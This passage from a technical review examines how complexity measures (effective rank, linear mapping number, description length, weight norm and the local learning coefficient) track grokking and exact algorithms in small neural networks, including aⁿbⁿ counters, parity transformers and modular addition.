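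After step 4,000, the effective rank of that matrix fell by a further 60% on average in the networks that grokked, but by only 15–23% in seven that memorized without generalizing. Because the rank fell in both groups, a fall alone would not have distinguished them, but its size did. All seven memorizing networks were trained with weight decay, so they are the kind of control missing from the experiments of DeMoss and colleagues, although the measure here is rank and not file size.

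The measured complexity also depends on the criterion for accepting a simplified network. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a two-layer network with squared-error loss and counted the directions its first layer needed to keep 99% of its test accuracy. This number fell from about 110 to 65 after grokking, but the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% stayed at about 122. The network had only become more confident, so larger output errors no longer changed its top answer. Training loss also depends on confidence, so a similar effect could influence the test in step 4 of DeMoss and colleagues' algorithm.

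In the transformers, by contrast, both counts were low at the end of training. The number of directions needed to preserve the outputs fell from 27–53 per matrix to 8–13. Most of this fall came while test accuracy was rising and the network was losing its memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues had found that the trigonometric circuit forms before the network loses these answers. Compression at this stage may therefore reflect the removal of the lookup table, some time after the network first learned the rule.

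DeMoss and colleagues go further and suggest that the change in complexity drives grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested a related idea by limiting the rank of a matrix from the start of training. They did this by writing the matrix as a product of two smaller ones. Because factoring a matrix affects the speed of learning by itself, they compared the results with a full-rank product. Limiting the transformer's first feed-forward matrix to 32 directions made no real difference, as grokking took about 14,350 steps instead of 14,100. Tighter limits delayed or prevented grokking, even a limit of 16 directions, although the finished solution needs only 13. Limiting the embedding matrix prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. Low rank is only one way to shorten a description, but imposing it early didn't help the network find the rule in these experiments.

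### Measuring the function instead of the weights

A measure that depends only on what the network computes avoids some of these problems. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) propose the *linear mapping number*, which estimates how many linear functions are needed to imitate a network. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each. The linear mapping number extends the count of these regions to networks with smooth activations.

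The calculation starts with two examples and moves from one to the other in a straight line. If the network applies the same linear function to both, its outputs also change along a straight line. For each output, r² measures how closely a straight line fits the change, and the average over all outputs gives a score between 0 and 1. The scores for all pairs of examples form a matrix. The absolute values of its eigenvalues are divided by their sum, and the final measure is 2^S, where S is the entropy of these shares in bits. If the examples fall into three equal groups, with scores of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the result is 3.

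Liu, Zhong and Tegmark trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on composing permutations of four objects, and on five-digit XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit. They started the straight lines at the first hidden layer. On all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorization and generalization. During this period, its relation to test loss was nearly linear, while that of the weight norm was strongly curved.

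On XOR, the number rose again after the network had generalized and then fell, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark suggest the network was switching between two correct rules. Each digit has four possible input pairs, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Handling them separately takes 5 × 4 = 20 linear functions, while treating (0,1) and (1,0) alike takes 5 × 3 = 15. If they are right, complexity can rise without the network returning to a lookup table. They didn't examine the circuits to check this.

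Rescaling a ReLU layer doesn't change the linear mapping number, because the outputs along each line stay the same. But the number depends on which layer the lines start from. On modular addition, only lines from the first hidden layer showed the slow change before generalization, while the numbers for the embedding and the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorization. A low number also doesn't prove that the network has learned a rule, since an untrained network is close to linear and also has a low number.

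Code length can also be measured on a model's outputs. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) does this for six-token strings from an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 60 tokens. Encoding a string takes 35.44 bits with random guessing and 20.93 bits with perfect knowledge of the grammar. If a model encodes a familiar string in fewer than 20.93 bits, it must have memorized something about that string. This test gives an absolute limit, which compressing the weights doesn't, but the experimenter must know the grammar in advance.

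## Exact algorithms scored by norm and by description length

The measurements so far used a trained network's complexity to infer what it had learned. Researchers can also start with a network that provably computes an exact algorithm and compare its complexity score with that of a network that is only approximately right. In the experiments below, description length usually gave the exact network a better score, and weight norm usually didn't. But a measure that scores the exact network better doesn't necessarily help training find it.

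### Networks that count

A common task for such tests is the language aⁿbⁿ, in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's, as in aaabbb. The network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. During the a's it can only give probabilities, because either another a or the first b may follow. After the first b, only one continuation is correct. A network that counts correctly will be right for every n, including strings longer than those in training, where a network that has stored its training strings will fail.

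*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) used a genetic algorithm to evolve small recurrent networks, which carry numbers forward from one step to the next. The algorithm started with 125,000 networks and ran for 25,000 generations, changing networks at random and keeping the better ones. It scored each network by the total length of a two-part code for the network and its training strings.

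The search used 500 strings with n up to 22 and found a network with a single counting unit. Each a adds 2 to the counter, and a constant bias subtracts 1 at every step, so the counter rises by 1 for each a and falls by 1 for each b. When the counter returns to zero, the network predicts the end of the string. Lan and colleagues proved that the network's probabilities are correct to within one in a million for every n. They also trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, and the best got 99.8% of the predictable symbols right.

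### The price of a weight

Their code writes every weight as a fraction. It encodes a whole number as a one for each binary digit, then a zero, then the digits, so 5 (binary 101) becomes 1110101. The receiver counts the leading ones to find how many digits follow the zero. A weight of 2/5 takes one bit for the sign, five for the 2 and seven for the 5, or 13 in all. Units, connections and activation functions take extra bits.

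The number of bits has little to do with the size of the weight:

| Weight | Added to the squared norm | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 127 | 16,129 | 19 |
| 0.337 | 0.11 | 41 |

In principle, the digits of one small weight can encode any amount of data. A network able to read those digits could store the 17,400-bit table for modular addition in a single weight between 0 and 1, adding less than 1 to its squared norm. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, use this possibility to argue against norm penalties, though they admit that gradient descent would probably never reach such weights.

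### Why exact counting can need large weights

Lan and colleagues then scored an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that controls its memory with *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of a stored value is kept at each step. Exact counting needs a gate of exactly 1, but the gate function only approaches 1 as its input grows. With a gate of 0.99, 37% of a stored count is left after 100 steps. They built an LSTM by hand with gate weights of 127, which bring the gates to within 10⁻⁵⁵ of 1. It handled every string up to n = 1,500, and their construction works for any n.

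It was compared with the best of 3,360 trained LSTMs of the same size. That LSTM was trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73, its imprecise count made it accept strings with one b too few. The table gives the lowest training score found in a small region around each network. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values.

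| Score | Near the exact network | Near the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Loss + L1 penalty | 2,480 | 163 |
| Loss + L2 penalty | 372,000 | 420 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The L2 score favours the imperfect network by a factor of almost 900, while description length favours the exact one by a third. The unnecessarily large value of 127 doesn't explain this result. With 20 in its place, the count would lose only about two parts in a billion per step, and the gate weights would still have a squared norm of about 10,000.

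Transformers show a similar connection between large weights and sharp decisions. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues proved in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) that a transformer approaches a discrete network with saturated activations as its weights grow. They found that the norm grew while language models were training. Penalizing the norm works against this growth.

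### What penalties do to an exact network

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested which penalties would preserve an exact network by starting their searches from networks whose predictions already matched the true probabilities. They had one such network for each of six artificial languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, matched brackets of one kind (Dyck-1) or two kinds (Dyck-2), nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a toy fragment of English. Some of these networks came from evolutionary searches, and they built others by hand.

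In one experiment, the genetic algorithm started with a population of copies of the exact network and could change only their weights and biases. Excess loss is the percentage by which test loss exceeds the lowest possible value.

| Language | Exact network: squared norm, bits | Chosen with L2: squared norm, bits | Excess loss with L2 | Chosen by description length: bits | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
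| aⁿbⁿ | 15.0, 139 | 4.4, 268 | 0.1% | 139 | 0.1% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 16.4, 241 | 5.8, 445 | 0.0% | 239 | 0.0% |
| Dyck-1 | 15.0, 113 | 5.3, 408 | 1.2% | 113 | 0.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 35.1, 579 | 29.4, 1,426 | 11.2% | 490 | 0.0% |
| Nested sums | 54.7, 967 | 17.7, 1,553 | 5.1% | 635 | 0.1% |
| Toy English | 61.0, 870 | 19.6, 1,704 | 39.3% | 552 | 0.8% |

In all six languages, the L2 penalty led to a network with a smaller norm but a longer code than the exact network, so the two measures ranked the pair in opposite orders. The L1 penalty also lengthened the code in every case, with excess losses of up to 12.7%. The description-length objective kept the code the same length or shortened it.

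The three largest L2 percentages depend on an arbitrary choice. Those networks gave some correct symbols a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced zero with 10⁻¹⁰. The small percentages don't prove that a network is exact, because the test weights each string by its probability. Strings of aⁿbⁿ with n above 20 make up only 0.08% of the total weight, so a network that miscounts at n = 73, as the trained LSTM did, could still score almost perfectly. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

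In another experiment, the search could also add and remove units and connections. The excess loss with L2 ranged from 1.4% to 21.3%. On both bracket languages, the network chosen with L2 had a larger norm than the exact one. The search chose it because it fitted chance patterns in the training strings. The L2 penalty favored the exact network in both cases, but was too weak to prevent overfitting.

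Selecting by description length also reduced accuracy somewhat in this experiment. On Dyck-2 it yielded a 327-bit network with an excess loss of 2.0%, although the weights-only search had produced a 490-bit network with no measurable excess loss. The first network was 163 bits shorter and needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training strings. At that rate, the second would have the better total score only with about 19 times as much data. Description length therefore has a critical dataset size, as Varma and colleagues found for weight norm, and below that size a short approximation can score better than the exact rule.

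### Gradient descent and meaningless digits

The third experiment used gradient descent instead of genetic search on three of the languages. This required exact networks with smooth activation functions. The smooth network for aⁿbⁿ had a squared norm of 719, compared with 15 for the earlier network, so the norm of an exact solution depends partly on which activation functions its units can use.

Training with an L2 penalty moved all three networks away from the exact solution and slightly reduced the norm of each. Excess loss rose from 0.1% to 0.3% on aⁿbⁿ, from 0.0% to 2.1% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and from 0.8% to 4.4% on Dyck-1.

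The same experiment also shows a weakness of the fraction code, which counts digits that barely affect the network's predictions. When Abudy and colleagues trained the aⁿbⁿ network without any penalty, its excess loss rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%, but the code for its weights grew from 274 to 5,524 bits because small updates had turned simple fractions into long ones. Any network trained by gradient descent has such digits, whether it has learned a rule or a table. This makes the LSTM comparison less convincing, because a person had chosen round numbers for the exact network. DeMoss and colleagues' method rounds away digits that hardly affect the loss, so a fair comparison would apply that step to both networks before counting bits.

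### A short solution that training misses

The fraction code's length also jumps when a weight changes slightly, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, looked for a smooth alternative for transformers. They first proved that a nearly ideal code exists. In their construction, a transformer acts as an interpreter for a universal computer, and extra tokens placed before the input hold a program, one bit per token. The other weights are the same for every program, so describing a transformer with a 500-bit program takes 500 bits plus a constant. As the transformer gains layers and context, its shortest description becomes at least as short as that of any other two-part code, up to a constant. On a small task, though, the constant could be larger than the rest of the description length.

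Their smooth version learns a mixture of bell curves that describes which weight values are common. Weights that cluster tightly around a few values take few bits to describe. If half of 1,000 weights are 0, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are −1, the ideal code uses an average of 1.5 bits per weight, or 1,500 bits in total. Changing the ones to 127 and the minus ones to −127 would leave this total unchanged but multiply the squared norm by 16,129. Shaw and colleagues proved that this kind of code can also be nearly ideal in the same sense.

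The test task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. The training strings had 1 to 20 bits and the test strings had 21 to 40. The reference was a simple program compiled into transformer weights, in which each layer handles one position and flips a stored bit if it finds a 1.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
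|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 100% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Random | Prediction loss only | not measured | 56.4% |

All three networks fitted their training strings. The compiled solution scored far better on the description-length objective, but training from random weights ended with a description length more than 3,000 times as long. These results used the Adam optimizer; plain stochastic gradient descent reached 49.6% accuracy, no better than guessing. Optimization also fell short in a tiny network that copied four bits. The hand-chosen weights had a total description length of 99 bits, while the best random start reached 337. There the learned mixture had collapsed into a single curve, so it no longer favoured weights that shared a few exact values.

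Evolutionary search had run into the same problem earlier. On Dyck-2, Lan and colleagues built a network by hand with a total score of 147,804 bits, but their search stopped at one that scored 148,497. The hand-built network was better and had the lower score, but the search did not find it.

*Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) proves that staying within a fixed number of bits of the minimum description length keeps the total prediction error finite, provided the correct model is among the candidates and the penalty for model length is at full strength or higher. Staying within a fixed multiple of the minimum gives no such guarantee, and the parity run missed the minimum by a very large multiple.

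Parity may exaggerate the problem because it is unusually hard for transformers. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, and *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that a transformer computing such a function on long inputs must sit in a very steep minimum, where small weight changes usually produce a different function. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with uniformly random weights almost surely fails at parity on long enough strings.

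Gradient descent can find exact algorithms when the training data show more of the procedure. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers that read, write and move on a grid. The training examples showed every symbol written and every move. After training on 25 examples of binary addition with at most three digits per number, a controller matched the correct procedure step by step on 5,000-digit numbers. Papazov and colleagues then extracted discrete machines from the controllers and proved that these machines carry out the intended algorithms. The proof for the neural controllers themselves relies on assumptions that the team checked by experiment.

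### From exact counters to modular addition

These studies mostly compare an exact rule with an approximate one, rather than a rule with a lookup table. The trained LSTM handled strings more than three times as long as any in its training set, so it had learned to count, though imprecisely. Its low norm doesn't show that weight norm would also favour a lookup table.

Another difference is that moderate weights are enough for modular addition, because the trigonometric rule only has to score the right remainder above the other p − 1 candidates. Counting without limit requires extreme weights, since the gates must lose nothing over any number of steps. This probably explains why weight norm can favour the rule on modular addition but not in the LSTM comparison.

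Norm and description length may agree more closely as functions grow more complex. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that the smallest norm that suffices to compute a function matches the length of its shortest program, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem covers only the smallest-norm network for each function, so it doesn't predict which of two given networks will have the smaller norm. It also describes what happens as complexity grows, whereas the exact counters studied here are all simple, with codes of roughly 100 to 4,000 bits.

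## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

A weight that tolerates coarse rounding takes few bits to describe, and a weight with no effect on the loss takes none. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much a trained network's weights can change with little effect on the loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the central quantity of Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory to individual trained networks and proposed a way to estimate it. The exact coefficient has a precise meaning, but nobody can compute it for most networks, and the estimates depend on several settings.

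### Counting weights with almost the same loss

Start at a minimum of the loss and choose a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. This volume shrinks as ε shrinks, and the LLC, λ, is the exponent that says how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

Some minima add a factor of (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. This factor changes much more slowly than a power of ε. With a single weight w and its minimum at zero, V(ε) is just a length:

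- If the loss is w², the weights within the tolerance lie between −√ε and √ε. The length is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
- If w has no effect on the loss, every nearby value is within the tolerance. The length doesn't shrink at all, so λ = 0.

Cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times shorter and the second 10 times shorter, and leaves the third unchanged. If the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a different weight, their exponents add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ has exponent 3/4, and a third weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. But the product w₁²w₂⁴ has an exponent of only 1/4, because it is small whenever either weight is close enough to zero.

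The coefficient λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify weights within the tolerance ε each time ε is halved, because each halving divides the volume by 2^λ.

### Why networks fall below d/2

If a model has d weights and its loss curves upwards like w² in every direction, each direction contributes 1/2, so λ = d/2. This holds for *regular* models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and no direction is flat. Every solution of a regular model has the same coefficient, so the LLC cannot distinguish a general rule from a lookup table in such a model.

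Networks have flat directions, and Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, work out how much one kind lowers the coefficient. An attention head compares inputs using two matrices, each with D rows and k columns, and only their product affects the result. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible k × k matrix and undoing the change in the other leaves the product the same, which gives k² flat directions. If both matrices have full rank and the loss responds to every change in the product, then

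λ = (2Dk − k²)/2

For D = 128 and k = 32, the head has 8,192 weights in these two matrices, and λ is 3,584 instead of 4,096. Symmetries that only swap neurons do not lower λ, because they produce separate copies of a solution with no flat direction between them.

Low rank reduces the coefficient further. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for *deep linear networks*, which multiply weight matrices together with no activation function between them, and Lau and colleagues restate it. For two matrices of the sizes above whose product has rank 10, the smallest possible coefficient is about 2,468. A network that uses fewer directions can therefore have a lower LLC, which links this measure to effective rank.

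The coefficient still depends on the architecture as well as the function. Lau and colleagues give the example of a one-weight model whose output is w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the model computes the table, and its squared error grows like w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. Near w = 1 it computes the simple function and λ = 1/2, so the table is the simpler solution by this measure. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, since real weights do more than blend two ready-made functions, but it rules out any general theorem that a rule must have a lower LLC than a table.

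### Curvature and rescaling

An older way to measure the volume around a minimum uses the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a regular model, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant. A single flat direction makes the determinant zero, so the formula no longer applies.

The second derivative at the minimum and the exponent λ measure different properties of the loss. The losses w² and 100w² have second derivatives of 2 and 200, but λ is 1/2 for both because steepness affects only the constant c. The loss w⁴ and a completely flat direction both have a second derivative of zero at the minimum, but λ is 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for the flat direction.

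Rescaling a ReLU network changes the Hessian too. The neuron in the earlier example has weights u = 3 and v = 4, whose product must equal 12. With the loss (uv − 12)², the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries is 50 at (3, 4) and 290 at (12, 1), although the neuron computes the same function at both points. The LLC is 1/2 at both, because one direction in weight space changes the product and the other doesn't.

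Lau and colleagues prove this invariance for any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss. Such a change scales small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive limits, so it can alter c but not the exponent.

### Loss against complexity as data accumulate

In singular learning theory, λ matters because of its role in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it with each example. The *free energy* of a region is minus the logarithm of its total unnormalized probability, so the learner favours the region where it is lowest. For large n, the free energy around a minimum with loss L is approximately

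free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

The first term measures fit. The second comes from the volume formula. With n examples, the learner can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, and the volume of weights within that tolerance is roughly n^(−λ).

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 50 and a loss of 0.11, while a complex one has λ = 100 and a loss of 0.10. Compared with the complex solution, the simple one has a loss term that is 0.01n higher and a complexity term that is 50 ln n lower.

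| Examples, n | Cost of worse fit | Saving in complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | simple |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | complex |

The preference switches at about 54,500 examples. If the two losses were equal, the simple solution would stay ahead.

Here n is the number of training examples, not training steps. A grokking run reuses the same few thousand examples, so n stays fixed throughout training, and the formula alone can't explain a change partway through. The formula also describes Bayesian learning, and no comparable theorem covers networks trained by gradient descent.

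### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Measuring V(ε) directly is hopeless with thousands of weights. Lau and colleagues instead explore the area around the trained weights w* and record how much the loss rises on average. They do this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at w* and record the loss L(w*).
2. Take a small step that combines a push down the loss gradient, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. With step size η, the update is −(η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] plus Gaussian noise of variance η. A small batch of examples is enough to estimate the gradient.
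3. Repeat for thousands of steps, and discard the early ones, during which the loss is still climbing.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract L(w*), and multiply by nβ.

The result is

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss − L(w*))

The one-weight cases show why this works. Without the pull, and with t = nβ, the sampler visits each w with probability proportional to e^(−tL(w)). For L = w², the average loss is 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives 1/2. For L = w⁴, the average is 1/(4t), which gives 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds 0.

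The theory defines λ using the average loss over all possible data. A lookup solution does badly on unseen data, so it may not be at a minimum of that loss. In practice, researchers find the minimum by training and compute the estimate from a finite dataset, often the training set, where a lookup solution can be at a minimum.

### What the settings do

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss. A lower β lets it reach points in the basin with higher loss. The value recommended in theory is β = 1/ln n. The factor nβ should in principle cancel the effect of choosing a different β, but in practice the estimate still changes.

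The other three settings fail in more recognizable ways, according to Lau and colleagues:

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Localization strength γ | The sampler drifts to other minima, and the estimate can turn negative | The pull drowns out the loss gradient |
| Step size η | The sampler explores too little, and the estimate is too low | The sampler becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or overflows |
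| Chain length | The loss is still rising, and the estimate is too low | Mostly wasted time |

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the aim is to choose γ so that the sampler covers the whole basin around the minimum but no neighbouring one. Even a moderate pull γ towards the minimum lowers the estimate. For the loss w², perfect sampling gives t/(2t + γ) instead of 1/2. With t = 30 and γ = 300, that is 0.08. Directions that are steep compared with the pull contribute almost fully to the estimate, while gentle ones contribute little, so an estimate made with a strong pull depends on curvature.

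To check the step size, Lau and colleagues borrow the acceptance test from an exact sampling method and compute how often it would accept the sampler's moves. They recommend an average acceptance rate of 0.90 to 0.95. A lower rate indicates numerical error and means the steps should be smaller, although they mistakenly recommend larger ones in the text. To choose the chain length, they plot the loss during sampling and run the chain until the loss is flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean they are seriously underestimating the coefficient.

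A negative estimate can also mean that the network was not at a minimum when sampling started, which is common in the middle of training. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the case of a loss that is linear in the parameters. The sampler moves downhill, so the average loss falls below the starting loss and the estimate is negative by an amount that depends on the localization strength.

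Cai uses another formula, t² times the variance of the loss during sampling. It needs no starting loss and also gives 1/2 for w². On the straight slope, where the first formula gives a negative number, this one gives a positive number of the same size, so a plausible positive value doesn't prove that the sampler has found a minimum. Noise from small batches also inflates the variance. In networks trained on MNIST digits, Cai estimated that this noise made up 77.5% of the raw figure at epoch 40.

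Invariance under rescaling is also harder to achieve in the estimate than in the theory. When Lau and colleagues rescaled the layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude, the estimate stayed the same within statistical error, but they had to adjust the sampler's step size for each layer by hand, using the known scaling factor. Without that adjustment, the sampler would have needed impractically small steps.

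### Tests against known coefficients

Estimates are tested mainly on deep linear networks, because Aoyagi's formula gives theoretical values for their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched the theoretical values. Each theoretical value is the smallest coefficient among all optimal weight settings, so it is only a lower bound for the particular setting they tested.

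Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, constructed networks whose local learning coefficient at the chosen weights is known exactly, and used them to compare five samplers. Each sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. Plain SGLD was accurate at less degenerate weights but consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. Two variants that adapt the step size for each parameter gave good results over a wider range of settings, but overestimated the coefficient at the less degenerate weights.

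This bias matters for comparing tables with rules. If a rule is the more degenerate solution, plain SGLD could exaggerate the difference between them.

Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp-based variant of SGLD, partly because it fails visibly when the step size is too large, while plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate. They point out that existing proofs that SGLD converges rely on assumptions that deep linear networks violate. Nobody has yet explained why SGLD works as well as it does.

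Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, tested the estimator on 14 small linear models with known coefficients between 9 and 25. Its estimates averaged 99% of the true values, but the researchers had tuned the sampler using those values. The estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true coefficients. Multiplying the width of the middle layer by the rank of the target gave a correlation of 0.99, so ranking these models correctly was an easy test.

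Shirodkar and Narayanan then estimated the LLC of 101 transformers that had grokked modular addition, with widths from 32 to 256. The estimates showed almost no relation to width, and sampling nine times longer at width 128 didn't change that. The researchers see this as a weakness of the estimator, since their spectral measures clearly separated the widths. But nobody knows the true coefficients of these networks, and a wider network that computes the same rule need not have a higher coefficient.

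Settings that suit one network can fail on another. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings carried over from a network with a different activation function gave an estimate of 157 ± 57 for a grokked network. For this reason, Lau and colleagues advise comparing estimates only between closely related networks sampled with the same settings. When they compared image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 this way, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower estimate and better test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached zero training loss.

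*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume itself instead of its exponent. This takes few samples rather than long sampling runs, and it works far from a minimum.

### From volume to code length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that the learning coefficient also sets a description length. There is a two-part code for n examples whose excess length is

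λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The excess is relative to a sender and receiver who already know the data's true distribution. Here λ is the smallest LLC among the weights that reproduce this distribution exactly, and m is its multiplicity. With λ = 100 and 10,000 examples, the leading term is about 1,330 bits.

The sender and receiver share the network's architecture and agree on a finite grid of the distributions it can express. The more volume a distribution takes up in weight space, the shorter its code. With n examples, the grid's tolerance is about 1/n, because a coarser grid would lengthen the encoding of the data and a finer one would use bits on differences too small to detect from n examples. At that tolerance the volume is about n^(−λ), so specifying a region of that size takes a code of length about λ log n.

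The theorem shows that such a code exists, but it doesn't give the compressed file size of a particular network. It also requires independent examples, a true distribution that the network can represent, and a fixed positive lower bound on the probability of every outcome. Exact modular addition gives every wrong answer a probability of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### The Pythia compression test

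Urdshals and colleagues then compared the LLC with practical compression in Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, using models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They call this number the critical quantization level. A model that needs more levels is less compressible.

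Over a large part of training, the critical level rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 for each model. Urdshals and colleagues left out all checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable, and they excluded some of the remaining checkpoints from the linear fits, so the R² values cover only selected checkpoints. In two of the smaller models, their quantization method failed at step 90,000.

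The LLC and the critical level both rose steadily during training, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. Plotting the critical level against the training step gave similar curves. A stricter test would compare models that had trained equally long but differed in complexity.

Other compression methods gave weaker results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with low-rank versions, models with a higher LLC were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads produced curves too uneven to compare with the LLC.

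The theory behind the test predicts that the logarithm of the critical level, rather than the level itself, should be proportional to λ, because a model with d weights should need about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. These two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. The formula also predicts far too few bits. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds, and with λ = 500, 6.9 billion weights and ε = 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, whereas rounding each weight to just two levels takes one bit.

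Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their LLC estimates are unrealistic for networks this large. The recommended temperature didn't give stable results, so they set nβ to 30 and γ to 300, which reduces the contribution of w² from 0.5 to 0.08. They kept these settings fixed across training, hoping the bias would affect all checkpoints of a model alike. Each estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end H200 graphics processor.

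## The local learning coefficient during grokking

If a general algorithm is simpler than a lookup table, the local learning coefficient (LLC) should fall when a network groks. Two recent studies of modular addition found that the estimated LLC rose early in training and fell later. But the size of the estimate depends on the network's width and the sampler's settings, and the theory proposed to explain the fall doesn't establish that the general algorithm has a lower LLC than the lookup table.

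### Growth with the modulus

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) reports an early test from a weekend hackathon. Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the LLC of small one-layer networks that had finished training on addition modulo p, for a range of primes. A lookup table must store on the order of p² answers, while the trigonometric rule only requires p numbers to be placed correctly on its circles. Doubling p should therefore roughly quadruple the LLC of a network that uses a lookup table, but only double it for one that uses the trigonometric rule.

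The estimates followed this prediction. In networks that had learned addition, the estimates rose almost linearly with p, at about twice the slope predicted for a single trigonometric circuit. To get lookup solutions, Panickssery and Vaintrob trained the same architecture on random tables in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter. The estimates for these networks grew roughly as p², but Panickssery and Vaintrob trust this result only up to p = 25, because their networks fitted larger tables less well. Up to p = 40, the memorizing networks still had higher estimates than networks of the same size that had learned addition.

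The number of frequencies a network learned had little effect on its estimated LLC. At the largest prime, the networks had learned between four and seven circuits, each with its own frequency, yet their estimates were within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob point out that counting steep directions with the Hessian would give either zero or a number that grows with each extra circuit. They expect extra circuits to leave the LLC unchanged only for a middle range of regularization strengths.

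They also estimated the LLC during training and reported that it closely tracked validation loss, even though the calculation used only training data. Partly trained networks are not at a minimum, so they kept the sampler from drifting toward lower loss by letting it move only at right angles to the initial gradient. One reader objected that the curve didn't show when generalization began. The estimate did start to rise faster around that time, but falling training loss could explain this.

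### The fall during generalization

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked the LLC over many more runs, averaging the results over 100 random seeds. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 53, using squared-error loss and very weak weight decay. The network had 1,024 hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. The estimates again came from training data alone.

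Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. The estimated LLC rose to a peak while validation accuracy was still low, then fell as validation accuracy climbed. Cullen and colleagues found similar curves with other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. They also found that higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalization and lowered the LLC peak. They interpret the pattern as a move from a complex memorizing region to a simpler general one, but they don't claim that the theory explains when the move happens.

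An average over 100 runs can't show whether the LLC falls suddenly or gradually in a single run. Cullen and colleagues also don't describe any control runs that kept the lookup solution, so it is unclear how much the estimate would have fallen without generalization.

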